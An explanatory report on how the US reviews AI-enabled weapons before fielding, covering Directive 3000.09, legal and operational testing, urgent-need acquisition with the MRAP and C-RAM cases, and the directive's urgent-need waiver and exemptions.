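# Wartime urgency, speed programs and the review of military AI before fielding

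## What is supposed to be checked before an AI-enabled weapon is fielded

Armed forces review a new weapon before fielding it, which means giving it to the units that will use it in operations. Lawyers determine whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, testers check whether it works, and security officials decide whether it may connect to military networks. For weapons that contain artificial intelligence, some governments have added checks on the data and design behind the software, and on how much of a strike decision the machine may take over. Together these checks make up pre-fielding review.

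An AI-enabled weapon is harder to check than an artillery shell, which behaves much the same from one year to the next. Software that recognizes objects in camera images can do well on the pictures its makers trained it on but badly in snow, in smoke or against decoys, and an update can suddenly change its behavior.

The United States has published its rules in unusual detail. The central document is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Its purpose, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, is to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit.

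To illustrate these checks, suppose a company offers the US Army a small explosive drone whose software recognizes military vehicles. The drone has two modes. In pick mode, an operator taps one vehicle in the video feed, and the software steers the drone into it even if the radio link drops. Engineers call this final phase terminal guidance. In search mode, the operator draws a box on a map, and the drone flies there and strikes whatever it classifies as a tank.

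### Legal weapons review

A military lawyer determines whether troops could use the drone without breaking the law of war. The best-known source of this duty is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state decides who does the review, and none has to publish the result. Ukraine is a party to the treaty, but the United States and Israel are not. The US armed forces instead conduct legal reviews under Pentagon policy, which Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including later modifications of them.

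The lawyer asks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether users can direct it at a particular military target. The drone carries an ordinary explosive charge, so only the last question is difficult. The answer depends on test data, such as how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armored vehicle. Without that figure, the lawyer has to rely on the manufacturer's claims. An adverse finding can stop the purchase or limit the drone to certain uses, such as strikes in open country away from towns. The review covers the weapon and its intended use, and the commander who orders a particular strike must still judge whether it is lawful.

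### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, engineers measure the drone against its technical requirements, such as how far away it recognizes a vehicle and how often it raises a false alarm. In operational test and evaluation, typical users operate the same drone in realistic conditions, with jamming, bad weather and an opponent who hides vehicles under nets.

Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are purchased. The tests should show that the weapon completes its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, breaks off or asks the operator for further input. For weapons that use AI, testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Changes made after the first round of operational testing,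 such as an improved recognition model from the company, require more testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

The military services run the tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that also reports to Congress, approves the operational test plans of major programs and of any others under its oversight. A US statute keeps major programs, such as a fighter jet, from moving past low-rate production until they have completed initial operational testing. A cheap drone may fall far below the spending threshold for a major program, in which case the service that wants it largely decides whether to field it. Even for major programs, DOT&E cannot veto fielding, and its main way to influence the decision is to issue an unfavorable report.

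### Responsible-AI assessment

A responsible-AI assessment checks the system against five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 and that Directive 3000.09 repeats. AI should be *responsible* (people exercise judgment and answer for the outcome), *equitable* (developers take steps to reduce unintended bias), *traceable* (the people involved understand the technology and can audit its data and design), *reliable* (it has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life) and *governable* (people can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways). The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 turned the principles into tasks for named offices.

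For the drone, the assessor would want to know where the training pictures came from, whether they included farm machinery, which vehicles and seasons the software can handle, and whether the operator can call off an attack in flight. Much of this overlaps with testing, but the assessor looks more closely at data and documentation, which may go unexamined even when a flight test succeeds.

This check has the least power of all the checks to stop anything by itself. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance, monitors AI in weapons and advises the defense secretary, but the directive does not require the officer's approval. Outside the senior review described below, compliance with the principles is mostly left to the service developing the weapon. The standard can also change, as it did in 2026 when the Pentagon redefined "responsible AI".

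### Authorization to run on military networks

The drone's control station exchanges video, maps and software updates with other military computers. Before a unit connects it, a designated security official must grant an authorization to operate, which amounts to a signed acceptance of the remaining cyber risk. The official considers whether an enemy could hijack the drone, read its video or use it to get into the wider network, but not whether the drone can tell a tank from a tractor. If the official refuses, the system can't connect to the network, and software that needs the network to run can't be used at all.

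Federal law makes agencies responsible for the security of their systems, while the Pentagon's chief information officer writes much of the procedure. That procedure can change quickly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on August 31, 2026, which took effect eight days later.

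### Senior review, and what makes a weapon autonomous

Some weapons need approval from three top Pentagon officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Before fielding, the officials verify that the earlier work exists and is good enough: a completed legal review, realistic tests, trained operators, controls that a trained person can readily understand, consistency with the AI principles, and a way to monitor the weapon once it is in use. The program stops without their approval, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement for urgent military need.

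Whether the drone needs this review depends on whether it counts as autonomous. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 text said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The senior review covers autonomous weapons and exempts purely semi-autonomous ones, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as applying to both.

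In pick mode, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the vehicle. In search mode it is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a place and a type of target, and under the directive's glossary a type, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific target group. A drone built with both modes needs the review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, chiefly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack by engaging equipment, not people, under an operator's supervision. A program that relies on an exemption is supposed to document the reason before development and again before fielding.

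Cases between these are less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one, or whether a human has still selected those targets.

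The same article describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same hardware can therefore meet the definition or not, depending on how its owner intends to use it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software which fuses sensor data and assigns targets can also meet the definition, yet readers of the directive still look for a drone or a missile. If the Army moved the vehicle recognition from the drone into a command post, the weapon might look simpler on paper even though the machine's role in the decision had not changed.

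### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level that applies to every situation. A commander may well meet the standard by sending the search-mode drone into a box that scouts have just found empty of civilians, but probably not by sending it into a town on old information.

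Even officers and officials misstate the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defenses against drones, told an audience that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". In mid-2026 a defense official gave the news outlet NOTUS much the same account of the directive, quoted in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

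The mistake matters because a rule requiring a human in the loop would forbid search mode, while the actual policy permits it if the drone passes the tests and the three officials approve. That procedure is the safeguard. If it were dropped, only the general law of war would apply, since there is no ban on autonomy.

### Which commitments are law

Governments have also made promises to one another. In November 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Like the US rules, it calls for legal review, rigorous testing within well-defined uses, oversight by senior officials where the stakes are high, and the ability to switch a system off. Some of these commitments are much easier for a government to drop than others.

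| Commitment | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Treaty law for its parties | The parties; a single state can only withdraw |
| Operational testing of major US programs | Statute | Congress |
| US legal weapons review | Pentagon policy; the law of war itself binds regardless | Pentagon leadership |
| Directive 3000.09, including senior review | Pentagon policy | Pentagon leadership, or the president by order |
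| AI ethical principles (2020) and Pathway (2022) | Pentagon policy | Pentagon leadership |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political pledge without legal force | Each endorsing government for itself |

Congress requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, to report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and, under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, to notify Congress of any waiver. These requirements tell Congress about changes but do not prevent them. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

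The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill of June 2026 would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

### Five things that can happen to a check

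When a force is in a hurry, a required check may be incomplete or late. This section defines five terms for the ways this can happen, using the imagined drone as an example for each.

- Waived: the deputy secretary of defense signs a waiver, and the search-mode drone goes to the front without the three senior approvals.
- Shortened: testers get two weeks on a dry summer range, although their plan called for three months and some snow.
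- Deferred: the Army ships the drones now and schedules the operational test for after the first units have taken them into combat.
- Not triggered: the Army buys a version with pick mode only, so the rules never call for a senior review.
- Ignored: a unit installs the search-mode software on its pick-mode drones, and nobody requests the approval that the directive requires.

Only the last of these breaks a rule. Calling them all "skipped review" would wrongly accuse officials of violations and hide where the rules themselves require little.

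A waiver has a signature and a date, and Congress must now be told of it, while a check that the rules never triggered may leave only a memo in a program file. DefenseScoop (2023) cited a Pentagon statement from March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" up to then, more than six years after the directive first appeared. Perhaps no autonomous weapon had advanced far enough to need one, or programs kept to the exempt categories or interpreted them broadly. Uncertainty about the procedure may also have contributed. Someone who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) about the revision remembered that it had been unclear whom to ask or how to start the process. A count of waivers from those years would therefore not show how much autonomy the Pentagon was fielding.

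The remedies also differ. Congress can restrict a waiver power or demand reasons for its use. A deferred test needs a deadline and someone to enforce it. A shortened test is harder to detect because it may produce the same certificate as a thorough one, so an outsider would have to see the test plan and the data. A weapon that falls outside the rule can be brought in only by a new definition, not by stricter enforcement.

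A single weapon can also have several of these labels, because each label applies to one check. The Army might complete the drone's legal review, defer its operational test and not need a senior review.

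## Urgent operational needs: equipment fielded before testing was finished

When troops would otherwise die or a mission would fail, US commanders can file a formal request, called an urgent operational need, to get equipment faster than the normal purchasing system delivers it. The Pentagon developed this process during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, before it had AI-enabled drones to buy. The MRAP armored truck is the best-known product of the process and remains the standard example of fast purchasing that worked.

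### From request to purchase

Anyone may write a joint request, according to *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. The first general, admiral or senior civilian executive in the writer's chain of command must certify the urgency. The request then goes to a combatant command, such as the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, and on to the Joint Staff. The Joint Staff's deputy director for requirements validates the need, and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell assigns a military service or agency to meet it. Each service can also validate requests from its own units.

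The military can use the urgent-needs process before a war starts. AcqNotes' *Urgent and Emergent* (2014) distinguishes urgent needs, which arise during an ongoing operation, from emergent needs, which concern an operation that commanders expect soon.

The Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019), DoD Instruction 5000.81, sets the purchasing rules. The Air Force was still using them in December 2025, when it reissued the text in its own *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025). The equipment should reach troops in less than two years and cost no more than $525 million for development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A program manager compares the available products, including foreign ones, and must consider the danger to the requesting commander if nothing effective arrives in time.

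A second official, the milestone decision authority, approves each stage. This official asks whether the product can be in the field within two years, needs little development, uses "proven and available" technology, and can be bought at a fixed price. The official may grant exceptions on all four points. An earlier instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rapid Validation and Resourcing of Joint Urgent Operational Needs* (2005), also aimed at "readily available systems" that could meet a need within days, weeks or months.

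### Which checks can wait

Officials on this route normally skip the full test plan that a regular program needs, but may instead write a short one covering the schedule, the kinds of tests and the equipment required. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, monitors all urgent purchases but oversees only those it selects. For these, it approves the plans for operational and live-fire tests, and it must agree before production and fielding. For the rest, the service approves its own testing, and the instruction says only that a program "may require" a quick operational assessment before troops receive the product. The drone in the previous section could therefore reach a unit with very little operational testing without breaking this rule.

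Equipment can be fielded with known defects, even ones that affect safety. The milestone decision authority consults the users, decides which defects the manufacturer must fix before fielding, and accepts the remaining risk. The unit receives a description of the known hazards and is expected to work out tactics that reduce them.

Software still needs an authorization to operate, although security officials must have a process for granting it quickly. The instruction does not mention legal weapons review, responsible-AI assessment or Directive 3000.09. It directs managers to tailor or waive "regulatory requirements" as appropriate. That is weak authority for setting aside a separate Pentagon directive, and the senior review has its own waiver.

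After fielding, the program manager assesses how the equipment performs. Operational testers do this in the field if they can. Otherwise the manager may rely on feedback from users.

Congress also requires DOT&E to send it an early fielding report when the Pentagon commits a system under the office's oversight to combat before initial operational testing is complete, though the report cannot stop the fielding. "Rapid fielding does not mean we bypass testing," DOT&E (2010) wrote in explaining the requirement. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) counted more than 20 such reports since 2009, on equipment that included helicopter countermeasures, radios and torpedo warning systems. According to the office, the services either fixed the problems before deployment or at least told commanders about them.

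### Keeping, scrapping or regularizing the equipment

Within a year of fielding the equipment, the service must appoint an official to study its performance, accidents and long-term need. The service can then scrap it, keep it for the current operation or turn it into a regular program with its own budget. A service that keeps the equipment for the operation must repeat the decision at least every two years, but the Department of Defense does not limit the number of renewals. A temporary purchase can therefore stay in use for a long time without the testing that a regular program would face.

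Britain has a similar route for what the Ministry of Defence used to call urgent operational requirements and now calls urgent capability requirements. For Iraq and Afghanistan, the Treasury paid much of the initial cost from a central reserve, and the armed forces had to pay from their normal budget to keep the equipment afterwards. One such purchase was the Mastiff, a British version of an American MRAP. The main difference is that Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review the legality of any new weapon under Article 36, which contains no exception for urgency.

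### MRAP: testing, building and fielding at the same time

Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicles are a family of heavy trucks that protect their crews from explosions. Improvised bombs had caused about 75 percent of US casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan as of July 2008, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009). Sullivan gave this testimony to Congress as a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The dates in his testimony and in GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) show how much the stages of the acquisition overlapped.

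| Date | Orders and deliveries | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders request 1,169 vehicles | None |
| November 2006 | Marine Corps awards the first contract | None |
| February 2007 | First 10 vehicles arrive | None |
| March 2007 | Production continues | Blast and road tests begin |
| September 2007 | Total deliveries reach 871 | Developmental tests continue |
| Late 2007 | First units are ready to operate | Operational tests begin |
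| May 2008 | Total deliveries reach 9,121 | Four of five main manufacturers' vehicles have finished operational tests |
| July 2009 | Total production reaches 16,204, with 13,848 in the field | Tests of upgrades continue |

Most of the delay came before any testing. The Marine Corps first answered the 2005 request with extra armor for its Humvees, and commanders kept asking for something stronger for another 18 months. The first contract came 21 months after the request, and the first operational units only about 12 months after that. Money and priority then sped up the program. Defense Secretary Robert Gates declared MRAP the Pentagon's most important purchase in May 2007, the program received a rating that put its contracts ahead of others, and Congress provided about $22.7 billion.

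The Navy official who approved production directed the program to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step. The Marine Corps first ordered four test vehicles from each of nine manufacturers, then placed larger orders as results came in. DOT&E approved the test plan in 2007, but the Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. As the previous section uses the terms, it deferred the operational test for the early vehicles but did not waive it.

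The trucks saved lives, but it is harder to say how many. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) put casualties among troops riding in MRAPs about 75 percent below those in Humvees. Kathleen Hicks was deputy defense secretary from 2021 to 2025, and the comparison appears in her account of Replicator, a later drone program. That figure alone does not separate the armor's effect from differences in routes, missions and periods of the war. Soldiers told interviewers that MRAPs suited convoys and route clearance but not narrow city streets or open country.

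Sullivan called the program successful and its results "very good overall". Army evaluators rated every variant survivable and effective, with limitations that included size, weight and mobility. A year earlier, while tests were still running, GAO had found that the overlap had put vehicles with "significant operational issues" into the field. Road tests had revealed problems with reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's trucks, and some design changes might require refitting thousands of vehicles. The government had also bought about 110 vehicles that it would never field as MRAPs.

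The most serious finding came from a test that the program had not planned. The program office intended to test only with explosives of the size named in the official requirement, although insurgents were already using larger ones. DOT&E insisted on the larger charges, and the tests exposed significant weaknesses and large differences in protection between the models. DOT&E says it reported these findings to commanders at once, despite resistance from the Army. Engineers then developed changes for trucks already in the war zone and for those still to be built. This is DOT&E's own account, from a report that argues for more testing, but it describes a specific intervention and its result. The program could move fast partly because an independent office could still force it to run a harder test.

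For Afghanistan, the Pentagon later bought a lighter, off-road version in a program that GAO put at $12.5 billion. According to the test report *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected All Terrain Vehicle (MRAP-ATV)*, testers planned to drive 2,000 miles before fielding, less than a tenth of the planned total, and another 24,000 in later developmental testing.

### C-RAM: an automated gun over a city

C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, is much closer than the MRAP to the weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers, because an MRAP does not select targets. The US Army asked for C-RAM in 2004 to protect bases in Iraq from insurgents' rockets and mortars, held a proof-of-concept test that November and sent the first guns to Iraq in 2005. The Army could move this quickly because the gun was a land version of Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter cannon that the Navy had used since 1980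 to protect ships from missiles.

A mortar round stays in the air for less than a minute, which leaves no time for a person to aim. Radar detects the round, a computer predicts its path, and the gun points itself. The operator checks that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then authorizes the gun to fire.

Using the weapon in a city instead of at sea created a new danger, because shells that miss an incoming round fall on whatever is below. The Army replaced the Navy's solid tungsten projectiles with explosive ones that self-destruct in the air if they hit nothing. This reduced the risk to people on the ground, although fragments still fell and a shell could fail to explode.

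The check for friendly aircraft addressed a danger US forces had recently seen. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot had gone through the ordinary purchasing system, but years of development and testing had not prevented fatal mistakes by an automated weapon and its crews.

The guns shot down incoming rounds in Iraq, but calculating a success rate would also require the number that got through. Their use there suggests that an automated weapon fielded in about a year could be useful when its task was narrow and a person could veto each engagement.

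No senior review took place, because Directive 3000.09 did not yet exist. Today C-RAM would probably be exempt as a supervised base defense.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

Sullivan thought MRAP differed from other purchases mainly because existing technology could meet its requirements. Hicks and Sherman likewise note that it "did not integrate emerging technology". C-RAM also used a proven gun, and its targets moved predictably. Insurgents could fire a mortar from a new place, but the round would still follow a ballistic path, and they could not disguise it as a civilian object.

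"Proven" means less for recognition software than for a truck. A truck that survives a blast in Arizona will survive much the same blast in Iraq, but software that passes its tests may not cope with new weather or camouflage. Under the urgent-need rules, an official could therefore call software proven based on tests that reveal little about how it will perform where troops use it. The original MRAP blast tests had a similar flaw, since they measured the trucks against the written requirement, not the bombs in Iraq.

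Enemies adapt to armor too, and GAO described insurgents who responded to better-protected Humvees with larger bombs and charges designed to pierce heavy armor. But troops can more easily tell when armor fails than when a drone picks the wrong target. A crew knows when a bomb has penetrated its truck, and engineers can examine the wreck. When a drone mistakes a tractor for an armored vehicle and destroys it, the video may end at impact and the operator may record a successful strike. The urgent-need rules accept user feedback as a substitute for testing in the field, but such feedback is poor at catching mistakes that users cannot see.

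Defects in targeting software also put different people at risk than defects in a truck. MRAP crews accepted an awkward truck in exchange for better protection, and the rules let the user community help decide which defects were tolerable. If targeting software often raises false alarms, much of the harm falls on civilians near the target, and the urgent-need procedure assigns no one to represent them. Legal weapons review partly fills that gap, so it matters more for a recognition drone than for a truck.

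There is also a good argument for fielding AI before testing is finished. Engineers can correct software and send it to every unit within days, while replacing the axles on thousands of trucks takes months. Early fielding also provides pictures of real targets in real conditions, which a test range cannot fully supply. Both advantages depend on someone recording the errors and testing each update before it goes out. Otherwise, a correction for snow could make the software worse in summer, and every drone would receive the same fault at once.

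The official guide to the urgent needs process quotes a motto that an "80% solution" within weeks is worth more than a 95 percent solution in two years. The MRAP's shortcomings were mostly poor mobility and difficult maintenance. A search-mode drone, however, might be unable to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, and in that case a commander should not accept the shortcoming in exchange for faster delivery.

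A program's cost also affects how closely it is reviewed. MRAP cost so much that the Pentagon designated it a major program, and DOT&E examined it closely. At $22.7 billion, it would far exceed the spending limits of today's urgent route. A recognition program costing a few million dollars fits under those limits, and DOT&E may never examine it, even though its errors could be harder to find.

Two weapons on DOT&E's recent lists of early fielding reports come close to being AI-enabled systems. The fiscal year 2023 list includes a March report on the Abrams tank with Trophy, which automatically detects and intercepts incoming anti-tank weapons, and an April report on version 1.1 of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. An early fielding report does not prove that a program began with an urgent need, but the missile program did begin with one, which the US Pacific Fleet stated in 2008. Operators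 choose the target ship, and the missile's sensors and software then find it among other vessels. It is unclear how much of that software uses machine learning. The missile first became operational on bombers in late 2018, ten years after the request, so urgency did little to shorten the development of a new seeker. None of the six reports listed for the previous year has an AI weapon in its title.

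The practice of learning from equipment already in use is spreading beyond urgent needs. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to break down the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing and to use data from the early operational use of new products. The office also wants companies to build diagnostics into military software so that problems are found sooner. In a drone that recognizes targets, these diagnostics could record that the software classified an object as a tank with high confidence, but someone would still have to establish what the drone had hit.

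## The urgent-need waiver in the US directive on autonomous weapons

A validated urgent need lets the military buy a weapon faster, but Directive 3000.09 still applies. A single sentence in the directive separately allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch counts this waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver's effect depends on which weapons the review covers and which duties remain once the review is waived.

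### Which weapons need the review

The current text, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023, requires senior approval for autonomous weapons but exempts four groups:

- Purely semi-autonomous weapons, such as the imagined drone with pick mode only.
- Supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, by engaging incoming equipment.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again under supervision and only against equipment.
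- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The third exemption was new in 2023. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive. He noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the second exemption covers only local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, while the third has no such limit. In *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (Breaking Defense, 2023), Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University said that almost any weapon on a drone flying over enemy territory could count as defending it. A robot dog that carries supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval and use it against tanks it happened to meet, even though tanks have people inside.

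The exemption for weapons that defend bases and ships also grew. Under the 2012 text, the weapon had to be at the base or on the ship it protected, so people were close enough to shut it down by hand. Since 2023, it may be elsewhere and connect through a network. Breaking Defense read this as allowing the weapon to keep firing after the network fails and nobody can see what it is doing. The text does not clearly allow that, because the exemption covers only "operator-supervised" weapons, which the glossary defines as designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator arguably no longer fits that definition.

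The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and systems that are not weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that laboratory work and field experiments do not need approval. At the time, this work included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany piloted fighters. The exemption ends when a prototype is fielded. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whether it was acquired through a prototyping effort or by any other route.

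An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. If they approved the search-mode drone for hunting tanks in open desert, the Army would have to return to them before sending it after trucks in a suburb. It is less clear what should happen when the company replaces the recognition model every month and each version differs only a little from the last.

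The military service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether the weapon needs a review. It can consult the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, created in 2023 with members from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing and AI offices. The group gives this advice only when asked and makes no decisions itself.

### What the officials look for

Before development, the three officials examine a design and a set of plans. They verify that commanders could exercise appropriate judgment over the drone, that it would finish or break off its attack within the intended time and area, and that the designers have accounted for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan, a plan for following the AI principles and a preliminary legal review. The requirement to consider non-targets was new in 2023.

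Before fielding, the officials check that the service has carried out these plans and completed the legal review. The directive requires both rounds of review for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields, which suggests that a drone bought ready-made would need only the second.

### What the deputy secretary can waive

A waiver can lift the requirement for the two approvals and everything in Section 4 of the directive, which contains the officials' checklists. It does not apply to the other sections, which assign many of the same duties to the services and commanders.

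| Requirement | Can the urgent-need waiver lift it? |
|---|---|
| Approval by three officials before development and before fielding | Yes |
| The officials' check that tests, training and legal review are complete | Yes |
| Legal weapons review by the service | No |
| Developmental and operational testing | No, but the deadline may go |
| Certification that operators are trained | No |
| Consistency with the AI ethical principles | No |
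| Commanders' duty to use the weapon with care and within the law of war | No |

The legal review is the most important of the surviving checks, but it is now less protected from waiver. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original directive, allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior review's requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 text omits those words. The services must still ensure that lawyers review any intended purchase or modification of an autonomous weapon, because that duty is in Section 2, which the waiver does not cover. The word "intended" also indicates that the review should come before the purchase. A separate Pentagon directive on the law of war also requires legal reviews.

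However, the waiver can remove the check on that review. Normally, three officials outside the service verify that the legal review is complete and that the service coordinated it with the Pentagon's general counsel. The directive gives the general counsel a role in reviewing weapons submitted for senior approval, but under a waiver nobody has to submit the weapon. Lawyers from the service that wants the drone could then conduct the review without much outside involvement. The old wording prevented this because it kept both the review and its place in the approval procedure. Scharre's notes on the revision do not mention the deletion, and the drafters may have thought the words were redundant.

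The testing requirement similarly survives a waiver. Section 3 requires realistic developmental and operational tests "regardless of the acquisition pathway", a phrase added in 2023 that rules out the argument that a fast purchase needs none. The standard became softer, since the tests must now provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, where the 2012 text had "ensure". Neither Section 3 nor the general policy on testing states that the tests must be finished before fielding. The explicit requirement to have the results before fielding is on the officials' checklist, which the deputy secretary can waive. An official in a hurry could therefore argue that waiving the senior review allows the Army to send the search-mode drone to the front now and do the operational test later.

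The clause sets almost no conditions. It does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require written reasons or a review after the emergency. The 2012 text referred to "urgent military operational need", which resembled the name of the formal requests described in the previous section. The current text drops "operational". Neither version requires a commander to have filed such a request.

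The revision also made a waiver easier to request. The 2012 text listed three officials who could ask for one, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and joined them with "and". The 2023 version lists four, with the vice chairman in place of the chairman, and joins them with "or". Scharre concludes that in theory any one of them can now ask without the others' agreement.

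Under the old wording, the three officials who had to request a waiver could instead approve the weapon themselves. A waiver was therefore useful mainly when all three wanted the weapon but lacked the test results or training that the checklist required. Now a single official can also use a waiver to get around a colleague who refuses to approve the weapon. The deputy secretary still has to agree, and field commanders and companies cannot apply directly.

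These limits bind only officials using the waiver clause, because the Pentagon's leadership can rewrite the parts of the directive that the clause does not cover.

### The record of reviews and waivers

The clearest public statement on the review's use is still one from March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Human Rights Watch cites a similar finding by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no completed review and said this was because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

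Pentagon officials have since become less forthcoming. On January 30, 2023, five days after the revised directive took effect, an official told arms control campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, although the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones fell under the directive. By October, DefenseScoop described a de facto practice of not discussing which weapons had been, were being or would be reviewed. In November, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that a new drone program might force decisions on lethal autonomous weapons sooner. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

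Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no program had combined a high degree of autonomy with the power to kill, or the Pentagon had granted waivers to any that did. The services might also have read the exemptions broadly, or failed to ask whether their weapons needed a review.

The state of the technology supports the first explanation. Even in 2023 the most advanced US programs were still experiments, which need no approval.

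Kallenborn's robot dog is poor evidence of broad readings of the directive before 2019, because the exemption he criticized did not yet exist. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon left more room for interpretation at the time, because the 2012 directive did not define "specific target group". A program manager could have treated all tanks of one model as a group until the 2023 glossary ruled that out. Scharre writes that the term had caused considerable confusion and considers its definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision.

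The Pentagon's statement implies that officials had not required a senior review for the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was already operational at the time. That would be a reasonable reading of the directive if operators always selected the target ship, and a fairly capable weapon could then have stayed outside the review without any hidden waiver.

No waiver is publicly known. The 2019 wording suggests that none had been granted, since an official would normally waive a review only after concluding that the weapon needed one. But it does not rule out a waiver, because a spokesperson might have considered a review that the deputy secretary had waived as no longer "required".

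Program managers may plausibly have neglected the directive before 2023 because, according to Scharre, nothing in the purchasing process made them ask whether it applied. The 2023 revision required the acquisition office to add that question to the process and named an office to receive requests. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give commanders and project managers a "green light". The clearer procedure should also reduce the need for waivers, because officials in a hurry are more likely to use a review they understand.

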